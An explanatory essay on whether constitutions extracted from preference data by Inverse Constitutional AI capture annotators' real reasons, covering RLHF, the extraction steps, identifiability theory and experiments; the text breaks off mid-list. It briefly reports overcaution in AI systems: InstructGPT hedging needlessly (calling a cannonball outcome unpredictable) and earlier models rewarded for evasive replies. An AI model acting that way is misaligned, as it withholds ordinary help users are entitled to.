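# Do constitutions extracted from preference data represent what annotators meant?

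## How a constitution is extracted from preference data

Developers of language models learn much of what people want by asking annotators to read a prompt and two responses and mark the better response. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) compresses many of these choices into a short list of written principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "select the response that is concise and to the point". A constitution is much quicker to read than thousands of response pairs, but it doesn't necessarily describe what the annotators cared about. ICAI searches for principles that let a language model make the same choices as the annotators, and a principle can do this even if no annotator chose for that reason.

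### Preference pairs

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The first response explains in two correct sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. The second gives the same explanation over five paragraphs, with a numbered list and a cheerful opening. The annotator picks the second. She may have wanted the detail, liked the list or the tone, or assumed that more thought had gone into the longer answer. The dataset entry is the same in every case, because it records only the prompt, the two responses, and her choice.

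The main use of such pairs is in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model designed to follow users' instructions. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs. The pairs train a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula

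$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

fits the labels as well as possible, which makes the difference between two scores equal to the log odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A later method, direct preference optimisation, works from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. Pairs also serve for evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own prompts to two models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a league table of models.

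Neither use of the data requires annotators to give reasons for their choices. If many annotators prefer five paragraphs and a numbered list to two good sentences, the reward model will learn to score the longer response higher, and nobody inspecting its parameters could easily tell which feature raised the score. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constitutional AI* that even publicly released labels reveal little about the goals of training, because no one can feasibly summarise tens of thousands of them.

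### From principles to labels, and back

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed writing the goals down first, as a list of principles. In their method, Constitutional AI, a model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises its own answer using a principle picked at random from the list, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model reads two responses and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still provide the labels for helpfulness. By its own account, the team chose the roughly ten principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

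Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long explanatory document, while its predecessor was a list. In the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it made the change because a model that has to handle unfamiliar situations needs to understand why its developers want something, which standalone principles don't explain. Extracted constitutions are still lists of rules without reasons.

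ICAI runs Constitutional AI in the opposite direction. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the labels and search for the principles. They state the problem as an optimisation:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n\}$$

$p_o$ stands for the original labels, $c$ for a candidate constitution, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ produces when guided by $c$. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) calls this share reconstruction accuracy. The condition $|c| \le n$ limits the constitution to at most $n$ principles. Findeis and colleagues used five in their main experiments and three when they extracted a constitution for a single user.

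The formula does not include the annotators' reasons, so two constitutions with the same agreement are equally good solutions, even if one recommends accuracy and the other length. Because the formula depends on the model $M$, a principle that any person would understand but that $M$ misapplies will lose to one that $M$ happens to apply well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution is a "lossy" compression of the data and that many different constitutions may fit equally well.

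Timothy Kostolansky, in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same year, also called his problem Inverse Constitutional AI. According to Findeis and colleagues, his procedure clusters the preference data first, then writes principles for each cluster, and does not check whether a model can recover the labels from those principles. Most later work builds on Findeis and colleagues' version, which includes that check.

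### The five steps

Nobody can search every possible list of English sentences, so the ICAI algorithm uses an approximation. It generates many candidate principles, reduces their number, and keeps the ones that score best. Each step drops or alters some information.

Some of what annotators meant is lost before the extraction begins. AlpacaEval, one of the datasets that Findeis and colleagues used, has labels from four annotators for every pair. The researchers reduced these to one label by majority vote and broke ties at random, so when the annotators split two against two, the algorithm has to explain a randomly chosen label.

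In the first step, generation, a language model called the discoverer model is given one pair of responses, told which one won, and asked to propose rules that might explain the choice. It isn't given the annotator's instructions or her other choices, so it can produce an explanation that depends on them only by luck. (Giving the model five pairs at once helped on two of the team's test datasets and hurt on the other two.) The prompt also limits each rule to ten words and asks for a standard opening, "Select the response that...". That leaves room for a rule about giving more detail, but not for adding that the detail is for students and must never introduce an error, so conditions and trade-offs are among the first things to be lost.

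Findeis and colleagues found it hard to get both positive and negative rules out of a single prompt, so they process each pair with two. In one of them, they falsely describe the selection as an attempt to find bad samples and keep users from seeing them, and they ask for rules that pick out something bad. The annotators had actually been choosing the better response. The false description adds variety, and the later tests should remove rules that do not fit the labels. But a rule can fit the labels and still reflect the prompt's slant. One of the published constitutions includes a principle in favour of the response that is "overly verbose and repetitive". The person who chose that response is unlikely to have described it that way, and the wording may well come from the prompt with the false description.

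The next step, clustering, groups near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each candidate principle into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences lie close together, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts them into $k$ groups. In the blue-sky example, "gives more detail" and "is longer" could easily land in the same group. Merging them does little harm if the goal is to reproduce labels, since the two rules will nearly always favour the same response. But it matters a good deal for annotator intent, because a careful annotator might give the first as a reason, while the second looks like a bias. Findeis and colleagues warn against setting $k$ too low, since good principles may then never reach the testing stage.

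Subsampling keeps one randomly chosen principle from each cluster and discards the rest. Whether "gives more detail" or "is longer" goes forward is therefore random, and a second run may produce a different result. Subsampling also discards how often the discoverer model proposed each principle, which could have been informative. If the model proposed some version of one principle for three hundred pairs and of another for only two, each cluster still contributes one candidate to the next step.

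The fourth step, testing, checks the surviving principles against the labels. A judge model, which is a language model that applies principles to pairs, reads a pair and a batch of principles and returns a principle vote for each principle: first response, second response, or not applicable. Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage as the share of pairs on which it gets a vote for either response, and its accuracy as the share of those votes that match the label. Three kinds of distortion can enter at this step.

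- The judge model's understanding of a word such as "polite" or "helpful" takes the place of the annotator's.
- The prompt forbids ties and demands a vote even where the model is unsure, so a faint difference in politeness counts exactly as much as a glaring one.
- The verdict on one principle may pull the verdict on the next, because the model answers for the whole batch in one go. Findeis and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker for comparisons than for absolute ratings, and they judged the votes reliable enough on their datasets.

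The last step, filtering, has more influence on the content of the list than its name suggests. The algorithm drops principles that do not help to recover the labels. It also drops every principle that the judge model finds relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, on the ground that such principles are too specific to generalise (the 10% is a default that a user can change). It ranks what remains by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect votes, and the top $n$ become the constitution. For a principle with coverage $q$ and accuracy $a$ on $N$ pairs, the ranking score is

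$$Nqa - Nq(1-a) = Nq(2a-1).$$

A broad but weak principle can therefore beat a narrow but reliable one. Findeis and colleagues report an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and a demographically diverse group of people. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" responses applied to 96.9% of the pairs and was right on 57.7% of those, which works out at about 15 net correct votes per hundred pairs. A rule favouring numbered lists was right on 71.6% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 17.7% of all pairs, which works out at fewer than 8.

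The cut-off would remove a principle that applied to only 8 pairs in a hundred, even if it was right every time and would have outscored the rule about lists. Some of people's firmest commitments probably look like this in the data. An annotator may believe that a response must never talk someone out of seeing a doctor, and may act on that without exception in the 3% of pairs where it comes up. By default, the algorithm discards such a principle as too specific. It also scores each principle separately, so several versions of one successful idea can fill the list. An optional extra round of clustering among the top candidates is meant to prevent this.

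The extracted constitutions are short. The one with the median score among those from AlpacaEval has five principles. They favour the response that includes redundant information, is verbose and repetitive, has more practical examples, uses more engaging language, or has more vivid imagery. Findeis and colleagues think it unlikely that the annotators consciously followed a rule favouring redundancy.

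To test a constitution, researchers give a judge model the whole list of principles with each pair of responses and ask it to pick one, at random if no principle applies. Findeis and colleagues compare the results with those of the same kind of model without a constitution, and find clear gains mainly where the labels go against the model's own preferences. Clifford and colleagues object that a bare list doesn't specify how to weigh conflicting principles, so part of any result comes from the executor, their word for whatever turns the list into a final choice. They also mention newer ways of finding principles, which, like their own variant, still start from bare labels. One uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that pick out recurring features in data, and another has several model personas debate candidate principles. Their own variant discards weak principles early and rewrites doubtful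 ones using examples where they succeeded and failed.

### What an annotator's intent might be

Whether a constitution represents what annotators meant depends on what "meant" covers. In the narrowest sense, it covers the considerations that influenced an annotator's choice on a particular pair. It can also cover the instructions she was trying to follow and the values she holds in general and would bring to other tasks. Those values may underlie the instructions or conflict with them. A label can reflect any mixture of the three, and ICAI cannot separate them.

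The InstructGPT project shows how much preference labels can depend on instructions rather than on annotators' values. Ouyang and colleagues write that their labels reflect the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that labelers were paid. They asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations. The same team of contractors produced the training data and did the main evaluations. A constitution extracted from the training labels could therefore rank helpfulness first, while one extracted from the evaluation labels could rank it well below truthfulness, even though nobody's values had changed.

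Similarly, Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests in an earlier project. For the Constitutional AI comparisons, the team instructed them to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. An extracted principle might well have favored evasiveness if it came from the earlier data and opposed it if it came from the later data.

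Instructions to labelers can have effects that nobody wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge), and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges so much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. If ICAI extracted a principle in favour of hedging from these labelers' preferences, the principle would describe what they did and could be traced to their instructions. But the people who wrote the instructions would reject it, and quite possibly the labelers would too.

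Which of these intents a constitution should capture depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three models of that role. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the evidence model, annotators supply information about something that does not depend on the designers, either a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the authority model, a representative group of annotators has the standing to settle how the system should behave, and its verdict binds the designers to some extent even where they disagree.

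Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective annotators by how often their labels matched the researchers' own. Another Anthropic project from 2022, which Coyne classifies as an example of evidence, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The example of authority is jury learning, which models every annotator separately and makes the practitioner decide which people determine the outcome, and in what proportion.

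Coyne mentions ICAI only in passing, but the distinction between annotators' roles applies to it too, because what counts as a mistake in an extracted constitution depends on the role. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the constitution should recover the intent behind the instruction sheet, and a personal taste for numbered lists that shows up in it is a fault in the labels. The same is true if the labels are meant to be evidence about facts. If they are meant to be evidence about a community's opinions, disagreement is part of the finding, and a single constitution extracted from majority votes hides it. The standard is strictest when the annotators had the right to decide, because a constitution they would reject then misreports their decision.

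Few datasets fit one role cleanly. Coyne uses "fragmentation" to describe what happens when instructions leave the role open. The InstructGPT labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left unclear whose idea of harmlessness to apply. One labeler may guess at company policy while another follows her own conscience or that of her neighbours, and neither may be able to explain the difficulty. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. InstructGPT labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, a rate that Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeler, so there is seldom a second judgment to check for disagreement. An extraction algorithm receives all these labels together, and the resulting list can mix principles from people who were in effect answering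 different questions.

### Three standards of faithfulness

Even with the intent fixed, a constitution can be faithful to it in more than one sense. Predictive faithfulness means that a model applying the principles makes the same choices as the annotators, especially on pairs not used in the extraction. Causal faithfulness means that the principles describe the features of responses that led to the annotators' choices, so that changing such a feature alone would change what annotators choose. Endorsed faithfulness means that the annotators read the principles and accept them as their reasons.

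In the blue sky example, suppose the principle "select the longer response" predicts an annotator's choices well. She may be looking for complete explanations, which tend to be long. Length then predicts her choices without causing them, and she would reject the principle. Or length may sway her without her noticing, in which case the principle is both predictive and causal, but she would still reject it. She might also endorse a principle that didn't cause her choices, such as "select the more accurate response", when she couldn't check the physics and went by the confident tone.

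Findeis and colleagues claim only that their constitutions predict annotators' preferences. They write that they cannot claim to reconstruct anyone's true reasoning process, and their software displays a warning to that effect whenever it generates a constitution. They also argue, reasonably, that prediction is enough for some purposes. If a rule in favour of redundancy fits a dataset, a reward model trained on that dataset may learn the rule whether or not any annotator followed it, and a developer would want to know. This argument supports using ICAI to find problems in data, but not to draw conclusions about what annotators value.

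The evidence needed to show that an extracted constitution is faithful depends on the kind of faithfulness claimed. Researchers can test whether it predicts annotators' choices by using labels that the algorithm has not seen. To test whether a principle caused those choices, they have to alter one feature of a response and see whether the choices change. To learn whether annotators endorse the principle, researchers have to ask them.

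## What theory says can be recovered from choices alone

A better discoverer model or a larger dataset would improve ICAI, but wouldn't remove all ambiguity about why annotators chose as they did. Labels that fit one explanation usually fit others too, and some of these explanations would remain indistinguishable however many labels were added.

### Many lists fit the same labels

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories about what happened. The effect occurs when many different models have about the same error. Breiman imagines a researcher who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. His three example equations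 use almost entirely different variables, so a researcher who reads the best equation as an account of what matters could easily have reached a different account.

Small changes in the data can lead to a different account. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data behind a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. He also describes an analysis of 155 hepatitis patients that identified four variables as the important ones. When the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron ran a similar selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four variables appeared in more than 60% of the results.

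Constitutions leave even more room for this. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles in their study of biases, and about 83 billion different sets of five can be drawn from them. The test sets used to compare constitutions can also be small. For AlpacaEval, the team used 65 test pairs at a time, which gives an accuracy near 66% a standard error of about six percentage points. One such test can't reliably distinguish constitutions whose accuracies are several points apart, let alone those within 1% of each other.

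Findeis and colleagues cite Breiman when they concede that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique and does not show a causal link to anyone's reasoning. They also warn that if several explanations fit a demographic group's choices, someone can misuse them by picking the one that supports a prejudice.

Even a single pair can be ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators also wrote down their reasons. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other offers help at greater length and asks what the two odd words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response, writing that the shorter one came across as "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. An observer who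 saw only her choice might well guess that she wanted completeness. Bell and colleagues picked this case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such guesses are wrong.

Brevity may not help to choose between constitutions, because a short one might predict the preference labels about as well as any other even if the annotators had weighed dozens of considerations. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that random noise in the outcomes produces many equally good models, and that where there are many, some are likely to be simple. Preference labels are noisy (the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons). Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, not text, so extending her argument to preference pairs is plausible but unproven.

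To learn which variables matter, she fits many good models to many resampled versions of the data and measures each variable's importance across all of them. The equivalent for ICAI would be to extract many constitutions and report how often each principle recurs. That would expose principles that appear only by chance. But a principle can also recur every time because it is a reliable proxy for the annotators' real reason.

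### An example with length and accuracy

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs and always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80 of the pairs. The principle "prefer the longer answer" reproduces 80 labels. The annotators actually followed the principle "prefer the more accurate answer", but a judge model has to apply it, and if the model identifies the more accurate answer in only 80 of the pairs, this principle also reproduces 80 labels. Both principles apply to every pair, so ICAI gives each the same ranking score of 60, which is 80 correct votes minus 20 incorrect ones.

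The tie depends on how often the judge model identifies the accurate answer. If it did so 90% of the time, accuracy would win by 80 to 60. At 70%, length would win by 60 to 40, and the algorithm would rank the wrong principle first, even though the annotators and their reasons are the same. Features that a model can recognise easily, such as length, have an advantage over features that are hard to check.

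Splitting the pairs by whether the accurate answer is the longer one also shows a difference that the total of 80 hides. The table gives the number of labels each principle reproduces in each group.

| Principle | Accurate answer is longer (80 pairs) | Accurate answer is shorter (20 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prefer the more accurate answer; judge model errs equally often on both kinds of pair | 64 | 16 | 80 |
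| Prefer the more accurate answer; judge model errs only when the accurate answer is shorter | 80 | 0 | 80 |

On the 80 pairs where the accurate answer is longer, both principles lead to the same choice, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart. On the other 20 they lead to opposite choices, and the annotators chose the accurate answer every time. If the judge model's errors are unrelated to length, the length principle matches the annotators' choice on none of these 20 pairs and the accuracy principle matches it on 16.

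In the last row, the judge model always picks the longer answer as the more accurate one, so the two principles get identical votes on every pair. Collecting more labels wouldn't separate them as long as the same model did the judging. Researchers would need another way to establish which answer is accurate, such as having experts check the facts.

A random sample is therefore an inefficient way to tell two principles apart. Among 65 random pairs, length and accuracy would favor different answers in about 13. If the longer answer were the accurate one 95% of the time, that number would fall to about three. It is much better to look for such pairs or write them on purpose, for example by pairing a short correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake. A few dozen of these would do more to tell the principles apart than thousands of pairs in which the more accurate answer is also the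 longer one.

This works only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of. If the accurate answers in those 20 pairs also sounded more confident, the annotators might have been choosing the confident answer, and testing that would require other pairs in which the more confident answer is the less accurate one. Real annotators are also less consistent. If they had chosen the accurate answer in 14 of the 20 pairs, they could have made the other six choices because they sometimes prefer longer answers, or because they misjudged which answer was accurate.

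### Preferences and errors

Telling a preference from an error is harder than telling two principles apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They describe an agent by two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the agent wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's reasoning, biases and lapses. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, $\pi$:

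$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into $\pi$. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the longer response may want long responses and be good at choosing them, want short ones and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing in particular and click out of habit. Her labels are the same in each case. More labels wouldn't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows the agent's behaviour in every situation.

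Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out contrived ones, such as an annotator who wants short responses and always fails to choose them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination of planner and reward function that yields $\pi$ contains enough information to produce $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The explanation "want nothing and do $\pi$" is just $\pi$ with a little added code, so it is among the simplest available.

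The agent with the opposite wants is nearly as cheap to describe. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An annotator who likes long responses produces the same labels as one who hates them but always chooses the response they like less. A program that models the first annotator can be changed to model the second by adding two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length, so the two models are about equally complex.

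The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. One could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only by building the answer in. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the contrived ones, since it would have to specify how strong every bias is and where it applies. They leave this as a conjecture. If it is wrong, the sensible explanation may be just as simple as the contrived ones, but simplicity still wouldn't single it out. They also sketch a proof that simplicity remains insufficient when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

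ICAI has a mild version of this problem. Its two generation prompts can turn the same choice into a rule for "more detail", which presents the choice as a sensible preference, and a rule for "overly verbose" text, which makes it look like a lapse. If the judge model gives both rules the same votes, the labels support them equally, and whether the choice looks sensible or mistaken depends only on the wording.

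Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what people want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. They can do this because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Behaviour alone can't supply these beliefs.

Reward models rely on an assumption of this kind. The formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference treats errors as random, and as rarer when the difference in value is larger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if an annotator never erred, her comparisons would reveal only the order in which she ranks the responses, but with errors of the assumed kind, they also reveal how far apart she values them. If she picks A over B 90%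 of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the log odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so the gap between A and B is more than five times the gap between B and C. For agents that plan over many steps, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same assumption to state exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable.

But the assumption that errors are random fails when annotators consistently err in one direction. If an annotator is regularly swayed by length and would regret this if she knew, the formula still counts her bias as part of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to methods that treat people as rational apart from noise.

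Researchers can at least measure how much of the labelling is random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what data this takes. For a given pair of responses, they define three quantities:

- $\mu$ is the share of annotators who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second.
- $\tau$ measures how far annotators' lasting leanings differ from one another.
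- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but only bound the other two, with $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$. An even split could mean that everyone wavers at random, that half the annotators firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference. If 70% choose the first response, then $\mu = 0.4$, and the share of hidden "neither" answers could be from zero to 60%.

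Researchers can recover $\alpha$ by offering "neither" as an option, and $\tau$ by asking the same annotators the same question twice. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts herself, equals $\tau/2$. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 42% of the time. If individual annotators also contradict themselves 42% of the time, the split doesn't reflect any lasting difference between them, but if they never contradict themselves, each has a settled view.

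Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. They assume that annotators with no preference are equally likely to choose either option. They also assume that an annotator's two labels for the same comparison are independent apart from her lasting leaning, which wouldn't hold if she remembered her first label. Repeated labels also can't separate a lasting value from a lasting bias. If length always sways an annotator, she will give the same label twice, just as she would if she valued length, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even after the noise is removed.

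In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who hold several priorities at once, and find that forcing them to choose when strong priorities conflict can distort their choices. Single comparisons may not reveal other priorities at all, because what those priorities require in one case depends on what happens in others. For example, an annotator may want a model to be equally critical of every political party, but she can't express that by choosing between two responses about one party. Flanigan and Si recommend asking people about such priorities directly.

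Another way to separate wants from errors is to look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and she stays in. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the procedure's parts mean what they appear to mean.

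Nobody can read an annotator's procedure in this way. The closest substitutes are records of what she checked before choosing and her own explanation of the choice. Both add information that labels lack, but they also need interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### What a short list leaves out

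Even someone who knew all of an annotator's reasons would lose some of them by writing five short principles. The compression that Findeis and colleagues call "lossy" involves at least four kinds of loss:

- Rare considerations disappear: a rule against revealing home addresses goes because it decided only two pairs in a hundred.
- Distinct considerations merge: "explains each step" and "gives more examples" both become "is more detailed".
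- Exceptions disappear: "be brief, unless the user asks for a full proof" becomes "be brief".
- Weights disappear: an annotator who would trade any amount of charm for one corrected error gets "prefer accurate answers" and "prefer charming answers" as equal entries.

Lowering ICAI's 10% cut-off would recover some rare considerations but not all. Bell and colleagues observe that principles models already follow seldom come up in comparisons. If neither response reveals an address, the label can't reflect the annotator's view on revealing addresses, however strongly she holds it.

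To look for this effect, they compared the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for particular choices with what PRISM participants had written that they wanted from AI before talking to any model. The HelpSteer2 reasons were mostly about direct and helpful answers. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the PRISM statements. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the contrast supports the argument but doesn't isolate the cause.

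Whether principles are merged depends on the clustering method. ICAI fixes the number of clusters in advance. Bell and colleagues instead set a similarity threshold, so a principle unlike the others keeps its own cluster. They also have a language model summarise the five most central principles in each cluster instead of keeping one at random. This should prevent the crudest mergers, but it helps less when two principles sound alike but reflect different reasons, because the method compares wording.

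Exceptions and weights are missing because a flat list has no place for them. As Clifford and colleagues point out, the judge model has to supply them, and it may not do so as the annotators would have.

Reconstruction accuracy is a poor way to detect any of these losses. Suppose that the rule about home addresses decides two pairs in a hundred, and that a constitution without it gets one of the two right by luck. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, far less than a test on 65 pairs can detect. Merging two considerations that always favour the same response doesn't lower accuracy at all. A missing exception lowers it only on the pairs where the exception applies, and missing weights lower it only where principles conflict. A constitution can therefore score almost as well as a full account of the annotators' reasons while omitting the reason they would defend most firmly. As with length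 and accuracy, the remedy is to collect pairs deliberately, such as requests for a full proof with one brief response and one complete one.

### Uses that don't need a unique answer

A constitution can be useful even when others fit the preference data equally well, as long as the use doesn't depend on which one is true. Rudin makes the same point about models in general. A readable model can use past crimes to help predict future ones, even though the past crimes don't cause the future ones and the model doesn't explain them.

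Finding biases is one such use, since a reward model can learn a harmful principle from the labels whether or not any annotator followed it. A constitution can still omit a harmful principle that the labels support, because many constitutions fit the same labels. Findeis and colleagues say that more prominent biases are more likely to appear in a constitution, but they warn users not to treat a constitution that shows no biases as proof that the data has none.

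Another use is labelling new pairs without paying for more annotators, where only the predictions matter. Findeis and colleagues add that a reward model isn't unique either, and that it is much easier to see how two constitutions differ than how two sets of model parameters do. But this use is safe only while the new pairs resemble the old ones. Suppose the new responses come from a model that pads its answers, so that the longer answer is the accurate one only half the time. In the example with 100 pairs, both principles gave 80 correct labels on the old data. On the new data, "prefer the longer answer" would give 50, while "prefer the more accurate answer" would still give 80 if the judge model remained equally competent.

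Claims about people need much more evidence than a good fit. Findeis and colleagues extracted three-principle constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, who had labelled nine and 12 pairs, and tested each constitution on the same labels. With so few labels, chance alone can produce a good match. If the votes of 400 principles on nine pairs were random, about eight principles would agree with at least eight of the nine labels. The team considered it acceptable to reuse the labels because it wanted to explain those choices, not predict others. Using such a constitution in a product as a description of the user's values would assume much more than that it fits a few of their choices.

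The same caution matters even more when annotators have the authority to decide how a system should behave. If several constitutions fit their votes equally well and the algorithm returns one of them, random draws and default settings partly determine what the annotators were supposed to decide.

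## Tests of whether a constitution reproduces the labels

It is easier to test whether a constitution predicts annotators' choices than whether it explains them, because testing prediction requires only labels and a judge model. The score is harder to interpret, though, because a judge model's choices resemble the annotators' on most datasets even without a constitution, so the constitution may contribute little to a high score.

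### ICAI's experiments

Findeis and colleagues began with synthetic data, labeled by rules they had chosen. They built three datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. For the "orthogonal" dataset, they picked rules that neither people nor models should feel strongly about: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the "aligned" dataset, truthful, helpful and polite answers win. The "unaligned" dataset has the same pairs with every label reversed, so the false, useless or rude answer wins. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did all the extraction and judging.

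For human labels, the team drew 65 pairs from AlpacaEval for extraction and another 65 for testing, and used the stronger GPT-4o for both steps. They then repeated the experiment with every human label reversed. The table gives the average share of labels reproduced over six runs with different random seeds. The middle column shows the result of using no constitution and reversing all of the default judge's verdicts.

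| Dataset | Default judge | Default judge, verdicts swapped | Judge with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, orthogonal | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| Synthetic, aligned | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Synthetic, unaligned | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 73% | 28% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | 27% | 72% | 66% |

The orthogonal dataset provides the clearest evidence that a constitution can carry information about the labels. The default judge got 38% right, which on 30 pairs isn't reliably different from guessing, and swapping its verdicts only raised this to 62%. With the constitution, the judge got 87% right. Findeis and colleagues also report that the principles extracted from the synthetic data often correspond closely to the rules they had built into it.

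However, they tested these constitutions on the same 30 pairs used to extract them. A small reward model trained on those pairs reached 100% on all three synthetic datasets, quite possibly by memorising them. When the team trained it on reversed AlpacaEval labels and tested it on new pairs, it scored only 38%. Five short sentences can't encode 30 labels so easily, but ICAI had selected the sentences because they fit those labels. The same constitutions would therefore probably score a little below 87% on new pairs about cats and ice cream.

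### Why planted rules are easier to find than human reasons

The synthetic tests are a sensible first check, because a method that can't recover planted rules is unlikely to recover what people meant. But they are much easier than the real task. In the tests, a single rule that fits in a short sentence decides each pair, and the labels follow it without error. An annotator comparing two answers to a medical question may weigh accuracy against tone while trying to remember her instructions, and she may make mistakes. She may also be unable to put her reason into words, in which case no candidate sentence will match it exactly.

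Even when the labels follow planted rules, the extracted constitution can include principles that nobody used. Findeis and colleagues varied the length of the constitution on the orthogonal dataset and found that accuracy rose from one principle to three to five, with little gain after that. Three principles would be enough if the algorithm found each rule exactly once, but it often doesn't, so allowing extra principles helps. A five-principle constitution for three rules must contain at least two entries that repeat a rule, restate part of one, or describe something else. The researchers can identify those entries here because they know the rules, which they don't with human labels.

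Results from Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, suggest how much harder ordinary data is. They ran ICAI on three datasets:

- For the synthetic one, they took 150 rejected replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to follow one of five principles from Anthropic's original constitution, and the rewritten version counted as the preferred one.
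- The semi-synthetic one comes from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses. They kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.
- The last is an unaltered sample of harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, and it is the only one of the three that tests human choices.

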